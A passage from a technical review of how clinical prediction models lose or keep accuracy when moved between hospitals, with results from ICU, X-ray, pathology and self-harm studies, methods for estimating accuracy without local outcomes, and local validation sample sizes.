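| Discharge, HiRID | 0.570 | 0.759 | 0.734 |

The scores for predicting death are high because the model uses data from the last 48 hours of each stay, when a dying patient looks very different from one who is about to leave. For predictions made a day earlier, the retrained models scored between 0.824 and 0.906.

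For predicting death, the source data remained useful even where local records were plentiful. On eICU and HiRID, one in four training runs from scratch failed, scoring below 0.8, and starting from the Boston model prevented these failures. For predicting discharge, the Boston model was almost no help at other hospitals. Pardo and colleagues explain that discharge depends on free beds, unit policy and national practice as well as on the patient's condition. This resembles the earlier example of a hospital with an unknown treatment policy.

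In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) compared three US health systems with a total of 122,251 intensive-care patients, using 12 outcomes such as death, low blood pressure and mechanical ventilation. LightGBM, a standard method that combines many decision trees, had an average AUROC of 0.793 when trained and tested at the same system and 0.715 when tested at a different one. Each system was the test site equally often, so the drop of 0.079 (calculated before rounding) comes from transfer, not from patients whose outcomes were harder to predict.

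More source records did not make up for this loss. Northwestern Medicine supplied three times as many patients as the University of Chicago, but LightGBM trained on Northwestern's patients scored only 0.723 at Chicago. It scored 0.787 there when trained on Chicago's own patients and 0.784 when trained on patients from all three systems. The lower bounds for concept shift also include a term that only local records reduce.

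However, much of the loss was specific to LightGBM. Burkhart and colleagues also trained a generative event model, a network that learns to predict the next event in a patient's record. It scored 0.810 in the health system where it was trained and 0.785 elsewhere, a loss of only 0.025. They appear to have fitted its final outcome classifiers to each system's own training records. If so, the comparison favors the network, because LightGBM was not fitted to local outcomes.

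Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records*, found a larger problem with a similar kind of network. They used a network trained on Stanford's records to summarise the records of patients at Columbia University's hospital, then fitted classifiers to Columbia's outcomes using up to 100,000 local labels. The Stanford-trained network did consistently worse than the same network trained on Columbia's records. It also did worse than conventional models built for each task.

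Under the theory of shared feature combinations, a new hospital needs few labels only if the combinations that matter there can be learned from the source hospitals' data. Stanford's data may not have been enough to learn the ones that matter at Columbia. Columbia's patients averaged 118 distinct recorded events a year, against 29 at Stanford, a gap that probably reflects recording habits as well as illness. The test covered only one network and one pair of hospitals.

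### What else can cause a drop

The Amsterdam result of 0.489 is no better than chance, which the impossibility theorems seem to allow, but it reflects the particular model more than the limits of what can be learned from Boston's data. Pardo and colleagues cite an earlier mortality model, by Lim and co-workers, that scored about 0.87 on the same database without local training, although the two tasks may differ somewhat.

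Part of the failure may come from how the model's inputs were prepared. Pardo and colleagues kept Boston's scaling of the variables when they tested the original model but recalculated it for the retrained versions. Amsterdam's data also lacked the comorbidity index, so every patient got the same value for it. The researchers checked that the units matched and concluded that the populations really differ. But rescaling the inputs requires no outcome data, so testing the original model with Amsterdam's scaling would show how much of the loss can be repaired only with outcome data.

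Two algorithms can also give opposite impressions of how useful the source data are at a new hospital. *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* reports a multi-center external validation that used MIMIC-IV as an outside site. At the shortest prediction horizon, its neural networks scored 0.956 to 0.963 there, while XGBoost, another tree-based method, scored 0.686 and logistic regression scored 0.630. A study that used only logistic regression would have suggested that the source data were of little use.

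The choice of source data also matters. *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) trained the same type of network separately on three datasets. The MIMIC-III model's AUROC fell by 4.1 to 4.8 percentage points on the other datasets, while the MIMIC-IV model's fell by only 1.0 to 1.8. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV both come from the same Boston hospital.

Differences in how hospitals record data can look like differences in disease. *PANCDetect* describes a model trained on insurance claims to predict pancreatic cancer. When predicting six months ahead, the model had an AUROC of 0.793 in one outside cohort and 0.711 in another. The paper attributes the decline mainly to the change from claims to hospital records, which have different codes, variables and gaps, but it also lists differences between the patients. A locally trained model would learn the local codes,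 so comparing the two models does not separate the effect of a change in coding from that of a change in the disease. To separate them, the analyst has to convert the records to a common format and repeat the test.

Matching patients can help show whether a performance gap comes from patient mix. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) first compared internal and external performance in the usual way and found a gap at four of five hospitals. It then repeated the comparison using only external patients who resembled the training patients. The gap remained more pronounced at one hospital, which suggests that the model was less reliable there for some reason other than an unfamiliar patient mix.

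### How much local data it takes

A very small local sample can sometimes give better predictions than a large source database. *When Validation Fails* (2025) reports on a blood-pressure model trained on MIMIC-III. Its $R^2$ for systolic pressure, the share of the variance it explained, was 0.25 on MIMIC-III. On eICU, with only the 16 variables available in both databases, $R^2$ was −0.115, so the model's squared error was 11.5 per cent higher than that from predicting the eICU average for everyone. Predicting with the average of $m$ local readings gives an expected squared error $1+1/m$ times that of the true average, so readings from nine eICU patients would have been enough to do better than the model. This is close to the result in the earlier single-lab-value example, where about 11 local records were worth any amount of source data.

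Local records help more when they are used to adjust an existing model than to train a new one. *PULSE-ICU* (2025) presents a network pretrained on intensive-care records and tests it on six outside datasets. Local training raised the network's AUROC by 0.20 to 0.25 on average. With 30 per cent of the local data, the pretrained network did better than a new network trained on all of it, except on eICU. This agrees with the theory, in which local records reduce error more when they are used only to correct a source model.

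Fine-tuning on local data may recover only part of the lost performance. The review *Deep learning in the early diagnosis of acute aortic dissection* cites a model for detecting tears in the aorta whose AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.67 at an outside hospital. Local fine-tuning raised it to 0.74. The review gives no score for a model trained only on local data, so the remaining gap of 0.12 could come from a harder mix of patients, too few local cases or a poor starting point for fine-tuning.

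Burkhart and colleagues compared a network trained on growing numbers of local patients with one trained at the other two health systems. The outside network was usually better when there were few local patients, but the local one became competitive at about 3,000, though the exact number varied with the system and the measure of accuracy. The bounds for concept shift have a similar crossover. With the full datasets, pooling all three systems added only 0.006 to the average AUROC of the best network.

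When an outcome is rare, a hospital may have to label a very large number of records to train its own model. In *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection*, Rozova, Chen and colleagues (2026) moved a model from a Melbourne hospital to a regional one 150 kilometres away. The model uses nurses' notes from the emergency department to flag cases of self-harm. They tested it on 329,655 later notes from Melbourne and 316,877 from the regional hospital. They measured its performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits rare outcomes because it accounts for the share of flagged cases that are real.

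The score stayed at 0.84 in Melbourne over four further years and was 0.78 at the regional hospital. Self-harm was slightly more common in the regional notes, which should, if anything, have raised the score. Those notes were about twice as long, used different expressions and more often described an overdose of medication.

The Melbourne model was trained on 319,288 labelled notes. Only about 1.4 per cent of that hospital's notes describe self-harm, so a small sample would contain few cases. Experts take up to 20 hours to label 1,000 notes, so labelling a training set of the same size at the regional hospital, about ten years of its notes, would take up to 6,400 hours.

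### Seven hospitals in Toronto

Hospitals in a single city can differ enough to affect a model's error. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* (JAMA Network Open, 2025), Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues studied a system that warns when a patient is at risk of dying within two weeks. They used the records of 143,049 patients on the general medical wards of five academic and two community hospitals from 2010 to 2020.

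Moving models from community to academic hospitals produced a detectable shift, but moving them the other way did not. Among patients aged 65 or over, the move from community to academic hospitals lowered the AUROC by 0.05. Covariate shift theory allows for this asymmetry. The community hospitals also admitted more patients from nursing homes, which Subasri and colleagues suggest as one cause.

Changes in testing reduced performance more in some groups of patients. One hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, BNP for heart failure and D-dimer for clots. These changes lowered the AUROC by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease, and the change in BNP testing lowered it by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. A switch to a more sensitive troponin test at two hospitals caused no detectable shift.

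Training on data from all seven hospitals raised the AUROC by 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals. Pretraining on community data alone raised it by 0.05 at the community hospitals, but the difference between the two gains is well within the reported variation. Fine-tuning on data from hospitals of the same type helped everywhere except at one academic hospital, where the model did best when the training data left out one of the others.

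Subasri and colleagues also simulated continual learning, in which the model keeps training on recent patients. Their best version detected shifts and then updated the model on the latest 60 days of records. They report that this raised the AUROC by 0.44 during the COVID-19 pandemic, compared with a model left unchanged. A gain that large is hard to believe, because even if the updated model had reached 0.90, the unchanged one would have scored 0.46, which is worse than chance. Updating probably helped, but the reported figure is not a reliable estimate of how much.

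### Hospitals that made the model worse

As Subasri and colleagues fine-tuned their model on more community-hospital data, its performance at the academic hospitals kept falling. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, looked for the same effect among 12 eICU hospitals. They predicted death from the first day's records, with 1,500 training patients and 400 test patients per hospital. Adding one particular hospital's data to the training set raised the AUROC of logistic regression by 0.08 at one hospital and lowered it by 0.01 at another.

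They then ranked the other hospitals by similarity to the target. Their measure came from a classifier trained to tell the two hospitals' records apart. For one hospital, they compared several training sets:

| Training data | AUROC at the target hospital |
|---|---|
| Target hospital only | 0.842 |
| Target and the three most similar hospitals | 0.855 |
| Target and a mixture of all the others | 0.842 |
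| Target and the three least similar hospitals | 0.826 |

These results agree with the theory of adaptive algorithms, in which a ranking of the sources recovers most of what an informed analyst would gain. But the differences are small, and the test sets contain few deaths. At most of the hospitals, 5 to 10 per cent of patients died, which is only 20 to 40 deaths in a test set of 400. The similarity measure was also a weak guide in general. Its correlation with the change in AUROC between hospitals was −0.30, which accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation.

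The harm also depended on the algorithm. For another hospital, adding even the three least similar sources slightly improved a neural network. In the theory, negative transfer likewise comes from the method, because an algorithm can always ignore a source.

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, found that pooling data from two hospitals can make a model less accurate for some patients. They used about 648,000 chest X-rays from four datasets and trained networks to recognise nine findings. For each pair of hospitals, they measured accuracy separately for patients with and without the finding at each hospital and recorded the lowest of the four figures. Adding the second hospital's images to the training set lowered this figure in 47 of 108 settings (43 per cent), even though the networks were tested on patients from both hospitals.

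The cause is usually a shortcut, such as using the hospital to help predict the disease. Pneumonia appears in 6.8 per cent of the images in one dataset and 1.3 per cent in another, and networks easily recognise which hospital an X-ray comes from. A network trained on both can therefore lower its training error by predicting pneumonia less readily for X-rays from the second hospital, but it misses more of the real cases there. In 37 of the 47 settings, accuracy rose for patients for whom such a shortcut gives the right answer and fell for the rest.

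Whether this counts as harm depends on the measure. A doctor who knows that pneumonia is rare at a hospital will also diagnose it less readily there and may make fewer errors overall. Average accuracy could have improved in some settings where the lowest figure fell. Compton and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut by discarding images until the finding was equally common at both hospitals, but this didn't always help.

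### Pooling and specialised methods

Methods that look for relationships common to all hospitals have not reliably beaten plain pooling so far, though we might expect them to if adding the wrong hospital does harm. In *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination*, Vanchhay, Hussain and colleagues (2026) collected 5,036 microscope slides of stomach tissue from five Korean hospitals. They trained models on four hospitals to recognise malignant slides and tested them on the fifth, leaving out each hospital in turn. A pretrained network computed features for each small patch of a slide, and a second model combined them.

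The paper's own elaborate combining model had an average AUROC of 0.837. A simpler method, which takes the largest value of each feature across the patches, reached 0.855 with the same data preparation. Part of that preparation is subtracting each hospital's average features, which needs no labels and only about ten slides from a new hospital. This subtraction raised the simpler method's AUROC from 0.843 to 0.851 at one image scale, but the gains were inconsistent across methods and hospitals.

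Nearly every method did worst on the largest hospital. Four versions of the elaborate model all misclassified the same 21 per cent of its slides. These slides may be harder to classify, but models tested on this hospital also had the least training data, with 2,400 slides compared with 4,838 for models tested on the smallest hospital. Separating the two explanations would require a model trained on the largest hospital's own slides, but the study tested every model on a hospital that was not in its training data.

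In the four intensive-care databases, Rockenschaub and colleagues found that models trained on three usually did about as well on the fourth as a model trained on the best single source, with some exceptions for kidney injury. This helps a hospital that doesn't know which source is best. It also resembles the theoretical result that an adaptive algorithm can keep much of the value of the best single source. However, the pooled models often overestimated risks and needed recalibration at the new site.

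Rockenschaub and colleagues also tried five methods designed for unseen hospitals, and none consistently beat pooling. The largest gain was for kidney injury on HiRID, where a method that equalises errors across sources raised the AUROC from 0.683 to 0.754. The same method lowered the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.15 on the other three databases. With only three sources in training, these methods have few differences between hospitals to learn from, and the theory of invariant prediction suggests that they may need many more.

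### Models that moved well

In the worst case under the impossibility theorems, a model without local labels does no better than a coin toss, but most of the models here did far better. Epic's deterioration index, which predicts death or transfer to intensive care, had a pooled AUROC of 0.79 across 542,983 hospital encounters in Patel and colleagues' review, compared with 0.80 in Epic's own tests. Individual results in the review ranged from 0.63 to 0.85. Patients' physiology and clinicians' training have much in common across real hospitals, and the hard cases in the proofs leave this out.

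A large and varied set of training hospitals may make unexpected failures rarer. Rockenschaub and colleagues cite earlier work within eICU in which ordinary pooled models already performed well across US regions, leaving little for specialised methods to improve. They suggest that with 208 hospitals in the data, almost every test hospital has a similar one in the training set. The bounds for randomly sampled hospitals also imply fewer failures as the number of training hospitals grows, but they do not cover a hospital from outside the sampled population.

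A model trained at another hospital can even outperform one trained locally. At one of the eICU hospitals, Shen and colleagues got an AUROC 0.06 higher by training on another hospital's patients than by training on the hospital's own. Only 1.9 per cent of the hospital's patients died, so its 1,500 training records contained about 28 deaths. At a hospital like this, a weak local model would make the loss from transfer look smaller than it is. Comparing the two models therefore requires enough local cases for training and the same test patients for both.

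## What can be checked before a model is used at a new hospital?

A hospital considering an outside model usually has plenty of its own patients' measurements, but outcomes may take months to collect. The hospital can estimate some quantities in the bounds from measurements alone, but it needs local outcomes or medical knowledge for the others.

| Quantity | What the hospital needs to estimate it |
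|---|---|
| Source error $R_P(h)$ | Labelled source records |
| Distance $D$, effective sample size, coverage of each kind of patient | Measurements from both hospitals |
| Outcome frequency at the target | Labelled source records and target measurements, if the only change is label shift |
| Concept shift, $\lambda$, transfer exponent $\rho$ | Target outcomes or outside knowledge |
| Target error $R_Q(h)$ | Target outcomes or outside knowledge |

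A simple count is often enough to check coverage. Suppose 5 per cent of patients at the target hospital are on dialysis, but none of the 10,000 source records comes from a dialysis patient. With 95 per cent confidence, fewer than 3 in 10,000 patients at the source hospitals are on dialysis, so the source data contain almost no information about this group.

Comparing whole records is harder because, as Chen and Xia point out, two samples from the same distribution look far apart when there are many features. This false distance shrinks only as $N^{-1/d}$ for $N$ records with $d$ features, so with 20 features, halving it takes about a million times as many records. To correct for this, they split each hospital's records in two and use the distance between the halves to adjust the distance between the hospitals.

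### Why accuracy can't always be estimated without outcomes

Suppose an analyst knows the source distribution and the distribution of the target's measurements exactly, and wants to know how accurate a given yes/no model is at the target. Compare two worlds in which the target's patients have the same measurements but opposite outcomes. If the model is right about a share $a$ of them in one world, it is right about $1-a$ in the other. The analyst has the same data in both worlds, so any method gives the same estimate $\hat a$, and

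$$|\hat a-a|+|\hat a-(1-a)|\;\ge\;|2a-1|.$$

The estimate is therefore off by at least $|a-\tfrac12|$ in at least one world. This minimum error is 40 percentage points if the model is correct for 90 per cent of patients in one world, and 50 points if it is always correct in one world. In the second case, answering "50 per cent" without looking at any data would do just as well.

Data without labels also can't show which of two models is more accurate at the new hospital, because reversing every outcome would reverse the order of their accuracies. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranks chest X-ray models for a new hospital without using its labels. Such a ranking can be trusted only if there is some other reason to rule out the reversed outcomes.

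In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved more generally that a method that must work for every classifier can determine target accuracy only if the data and assumptions are consistent with a single distribution of $Y$ given $X$ at the target. If two distributions are possible, some classifier has a different accuracy under each. In this sense, estimating accuracy is as hard as finding the best predictor.

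An analyst can't always tell whether a change is pure covariate shift or pure label shift, even when it is known to be one of the two. In a hospital version of an example by Garg and colleagues, the finding from the earlier label-shift example (present in 80 per cent of sick patients and 10 per cent of healthy ones) occurs in 11 per cent of the source's patients and 24 per cent of the target's. A rule predicts disease for everyone with the finding.

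| | Label shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Target patients who are ill | 20% | 4% |
| Flagged patients who are ill | 67% | 14% |
| Target error of the rule | 12% | 21% |

### Estimates that depend on an added assumption

According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), methods for estimating performance without labels commonly assume that the distribution of $Y$ given $X$ stays the same. Under that assumption, the analyst can measure the model's error on reweighted source records. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) allows the outcome and a few features to shift together, and reports estimates of target error 30 to 70 per cent better than earlier methods.

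Garg and colleagues estimate accuracy on the target from the model's confidence. They choose a confidence threshold so that the share of source cases above it equals the model's accuracy on the source. Their estimate is the share of target cases above that threshold. On photographs, satellite images and text, the estimates were typically off by 1 to 5 percentage points under natural shifts. They were off by 7 to 18 points when the target contained subgroups that were missing from the training data.

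Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, estimate a model's accuracy from its confidence, which they adjust separately for each diagnosis, and average several such estimates. They trained a model on one collection of skin-lesion images and applied it to seven from other institutions. Their accuracy estimates were off by 3.9 points on average, compared with 8.3 for the standard threshold method and 20.8 for raw confidence. They used a different combination of estimates for each task, so a hospital that had to choose one in advance might get less accurate estimates.

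The method was much less reliable for some scans. Li and colleagues also estimated how well a model's outlines of organs and lesions overlapped with experts' outlines, on a scale from 0 to 100. The estimates were off by an average of 1.6 points for the prostate and 2.6 for the heart, but 25.5 for brain lesions on images from 12 other scanners. The average error was only 2.1 points on brain scans that the researchers had distorted artificially, so a test on simulated shifts would have made the method look more reliable than it was on real ones. Li and colleagues advise checking a small labelled sample when the shift may be severe.

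In *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024) estimate a model's AUROC at other hospitals using only data from the training hospital. They shuffle the pixels of each X-ray, or the equivalent parts of other records, and train a second model on the shuffled data. Shuffling destroys the anatomy, so whatever the second model learns probably reflects how the hospital collects its data. Their estimate is the original model's AUROC minus the second model's, plus 0.5.

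The formula predicted an AUROC of 0.73 for one chest X-ray model, which matched its AUROC at Stanford. For a heart-tracing model, it predicted 0.52, but the true figure was 0.70. On average, the estimates were 0.04 too low. The formula also predicts the same AUROC for every new hospital, so it can't show which hospitals a model suits.

Some developers display a heatmap of the parts of an image that influenced the model, hoping that doctors will notice individual errors. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether heatmaps can reveal errors in two networks trained at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and used at Stanford and in Hanoi. They measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest. The model's confidence alone separated right from wrong positive findings only modestly, with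 an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.69, and adding the heatmap measure raised this by at most about 0.01. For one network, adding it made detection worse in Hanoi, because concentrated heatmaps went with slightly more errors at NIH but fewer in Hanoi.

### A bound that covers both kinds of shift

Chen and Xia's bound, which compares each source patient with similar target patients, includes both covariate shift and concept shift, and an analyst can estimate both from samples. When error is the absolute difference between prediction and outcome, the bound is

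$$R_Q(h)\;\le\;R_P(h)+L_h\,S_X+S_{Y\mid X}.$$

The calculation pairs source patients with target patients so that the total distance between their measurements is small. $S_X$ is essentially the average distance between paired patients' measurements, and $S_{Y\mid X}$ is the average distance between their outcome distributions. $L_h$ is the maximum rate at which the model's prediction changes with the measurements.

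The bound can be far too high even when the model is perfect. Suppose length of stay rises by half a day per unit of a lab value at both hospitals, and the model has learned this relationship exactly. If lab values are all 2 units higher at the target hospital, $L_hS_X$ is one day. $S_{Y\mid X}$ is also one day, because the paired patients have different lab values and so different stays. The bound is then two days, although the true error is zero.

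Random variation in outcomes raises the estimate further. If every patient at two identical hospitals has a 30 per cent risk of readmission, the true $S_{Y\mid X}$ is zero. But the estimator gives about 0.42, because it compares the outcomes of individual patients, and two such patients have different outcomes 42 per cent of the time. Chen and Xia prove a limit on this bias that depends on how unpredictable the outcomes are. They expect the bias to be small in practice, but many clinical outcomes are hard to predict.

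The bound was tested on a regression task with enzymes, not on hospital data. A small network was trained on the largest of 180 enzyme families and applied to the other 179. Most of the plotted test errors lie just below the bound, which suggests that it can be fairly tight when the measurements largely determine the outcome.

The analyst needs labelled records from the target hospital to estimate $S_{Y\mid X}$, and can use the same records to measure the model's error directly. The bound is more useful for explaining a high error, because it separates the contributions of patient mix and concept shift.

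### How many labelled cases a local test needs

A local test applies the finished model to a random sample of the hospital's patients and compares its predictions with their outcomes. To estimate a rate $p$ to within $w$ with 95 per cent confidence, the hospital needs about

$$m=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{w^2}$$

labelled cases. This number is largest at $p=0.5$, where estimating an error rate to within 3 percentage points takes about 1,070 cases. A hospital that can safely assume a lower error rate needs fewer.

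Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags, so patients without the disease don't count towards it. In the last column of the table, 2 per cent of patients are assumed to have the disease.

| Expected rate | Cases for ±5 points | Cases for ±3 points | Patients to label for sensitivity, ±3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 385 | 1,068 | 53,400 |
| 80% | 246 | 683 | 34,200 |
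| 90% | 139 | 385 | 19,300 |

In the earlier example, about 1.4 per cent of nurses' notes describe self-harm. To find 1,068 such notes in a random sample, experts would have to read about 76,000, which could take 1,500 hours. That is less than a quarter of the time needed to label a full training set. Estimating the share of flagged notes that describe self-harm would take much less time, because experts would have to read only the flagged notes.

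Hospitals can detect a large failure with far fewer cases. Chapagai and colleagues set alert thresholds on NIH data and used them at Stanford, where one network's sensitivity for edema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 42 per cent to 0.8 per cent (one of 121 cases). Its AUROC for edema at Stanford was still above 0.82, so reporting only the AUROC would have hidden the problem. Ten labelled edema cases would probably have been enough to reveal the drop, because a network with 42 per cent sensitivity would miss all ten only 0.4 per cent of the time.

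Checking a model takes fewer labels than training one because the check concerns a single rule. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the measured error of a fixed rule on $m$ records differs from its true error by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. The number of features doesn't appear in this formula. An algorithm that chooses among $J$ rules needs accurate estimates for all of them at once. Adding up the $J$ probabilities gives a sufficient number of labels, for a failure probability of $\delta$:

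$$m=\frac{\ln(2J/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $\varepsilon=\delta=0.05$, this is 738 labels for one rule, 2,120 for a thousand rules and 14,600 for $2^{100}$ rules. The figure for one rule is higher than the 385 in the table because Hoeffding's inequality is cruder than the normal approximation. The earlier requirement for training locally with a VC dimension of 100 was about 40,000 labels.

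Resetting an alert threshold needs little training data, because cut-offs on a single score have a VC dimension of only 1. At Stanford, where the network still ranked edema cases well, resetting the threshold with a modest number of local labels could have restored much of its sensitivity, though with more false alarms. The hospital would then need fresh cases to test the new threshold, since a threshold tends to perform better on the cases used to choose it.

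A local test measures the model's error at the new hospital but not its excess risk, so it doesn't show whether another model could do better there. The result also applies only while patients and practice remain similar to those in the test sample.

### Guidance on local validation

*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* (2025) is professional guidance from the Joint Commission (the main US hospital accreditor) and the Coalition for Health AI, and it supplements the rules of regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration. It advises hospitals to ask a vendor how it tested a tool and whether it is willing to tune or validate the tool on a sample representative of where it will be used. It also advises hospitals to make sure that algorithms are "appropriately tuned and/or tested on local data" and to keep monitoring tools after deployment, more often when a tool informs clinical decisions.

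The guidance sets no sample size or minimum accuracy. Its "and/or" wording also allows a hospital to tune a model locally without testing it afterwards, which would leave the hospital not knowing the model's error. A hospital that wants a meaningful test has to decide for itself which rate matters and how precisely to measure it.

The Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification based on this work in June 2026, and Hackensack Meridian Health (2026) announced in July that it was the first health system to earn it. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* lists validation of safety and performance among the areas the certification covers. The programme certifies organisations, not individual products, so a certificate is not evidence that a particular model will work at another hospital.
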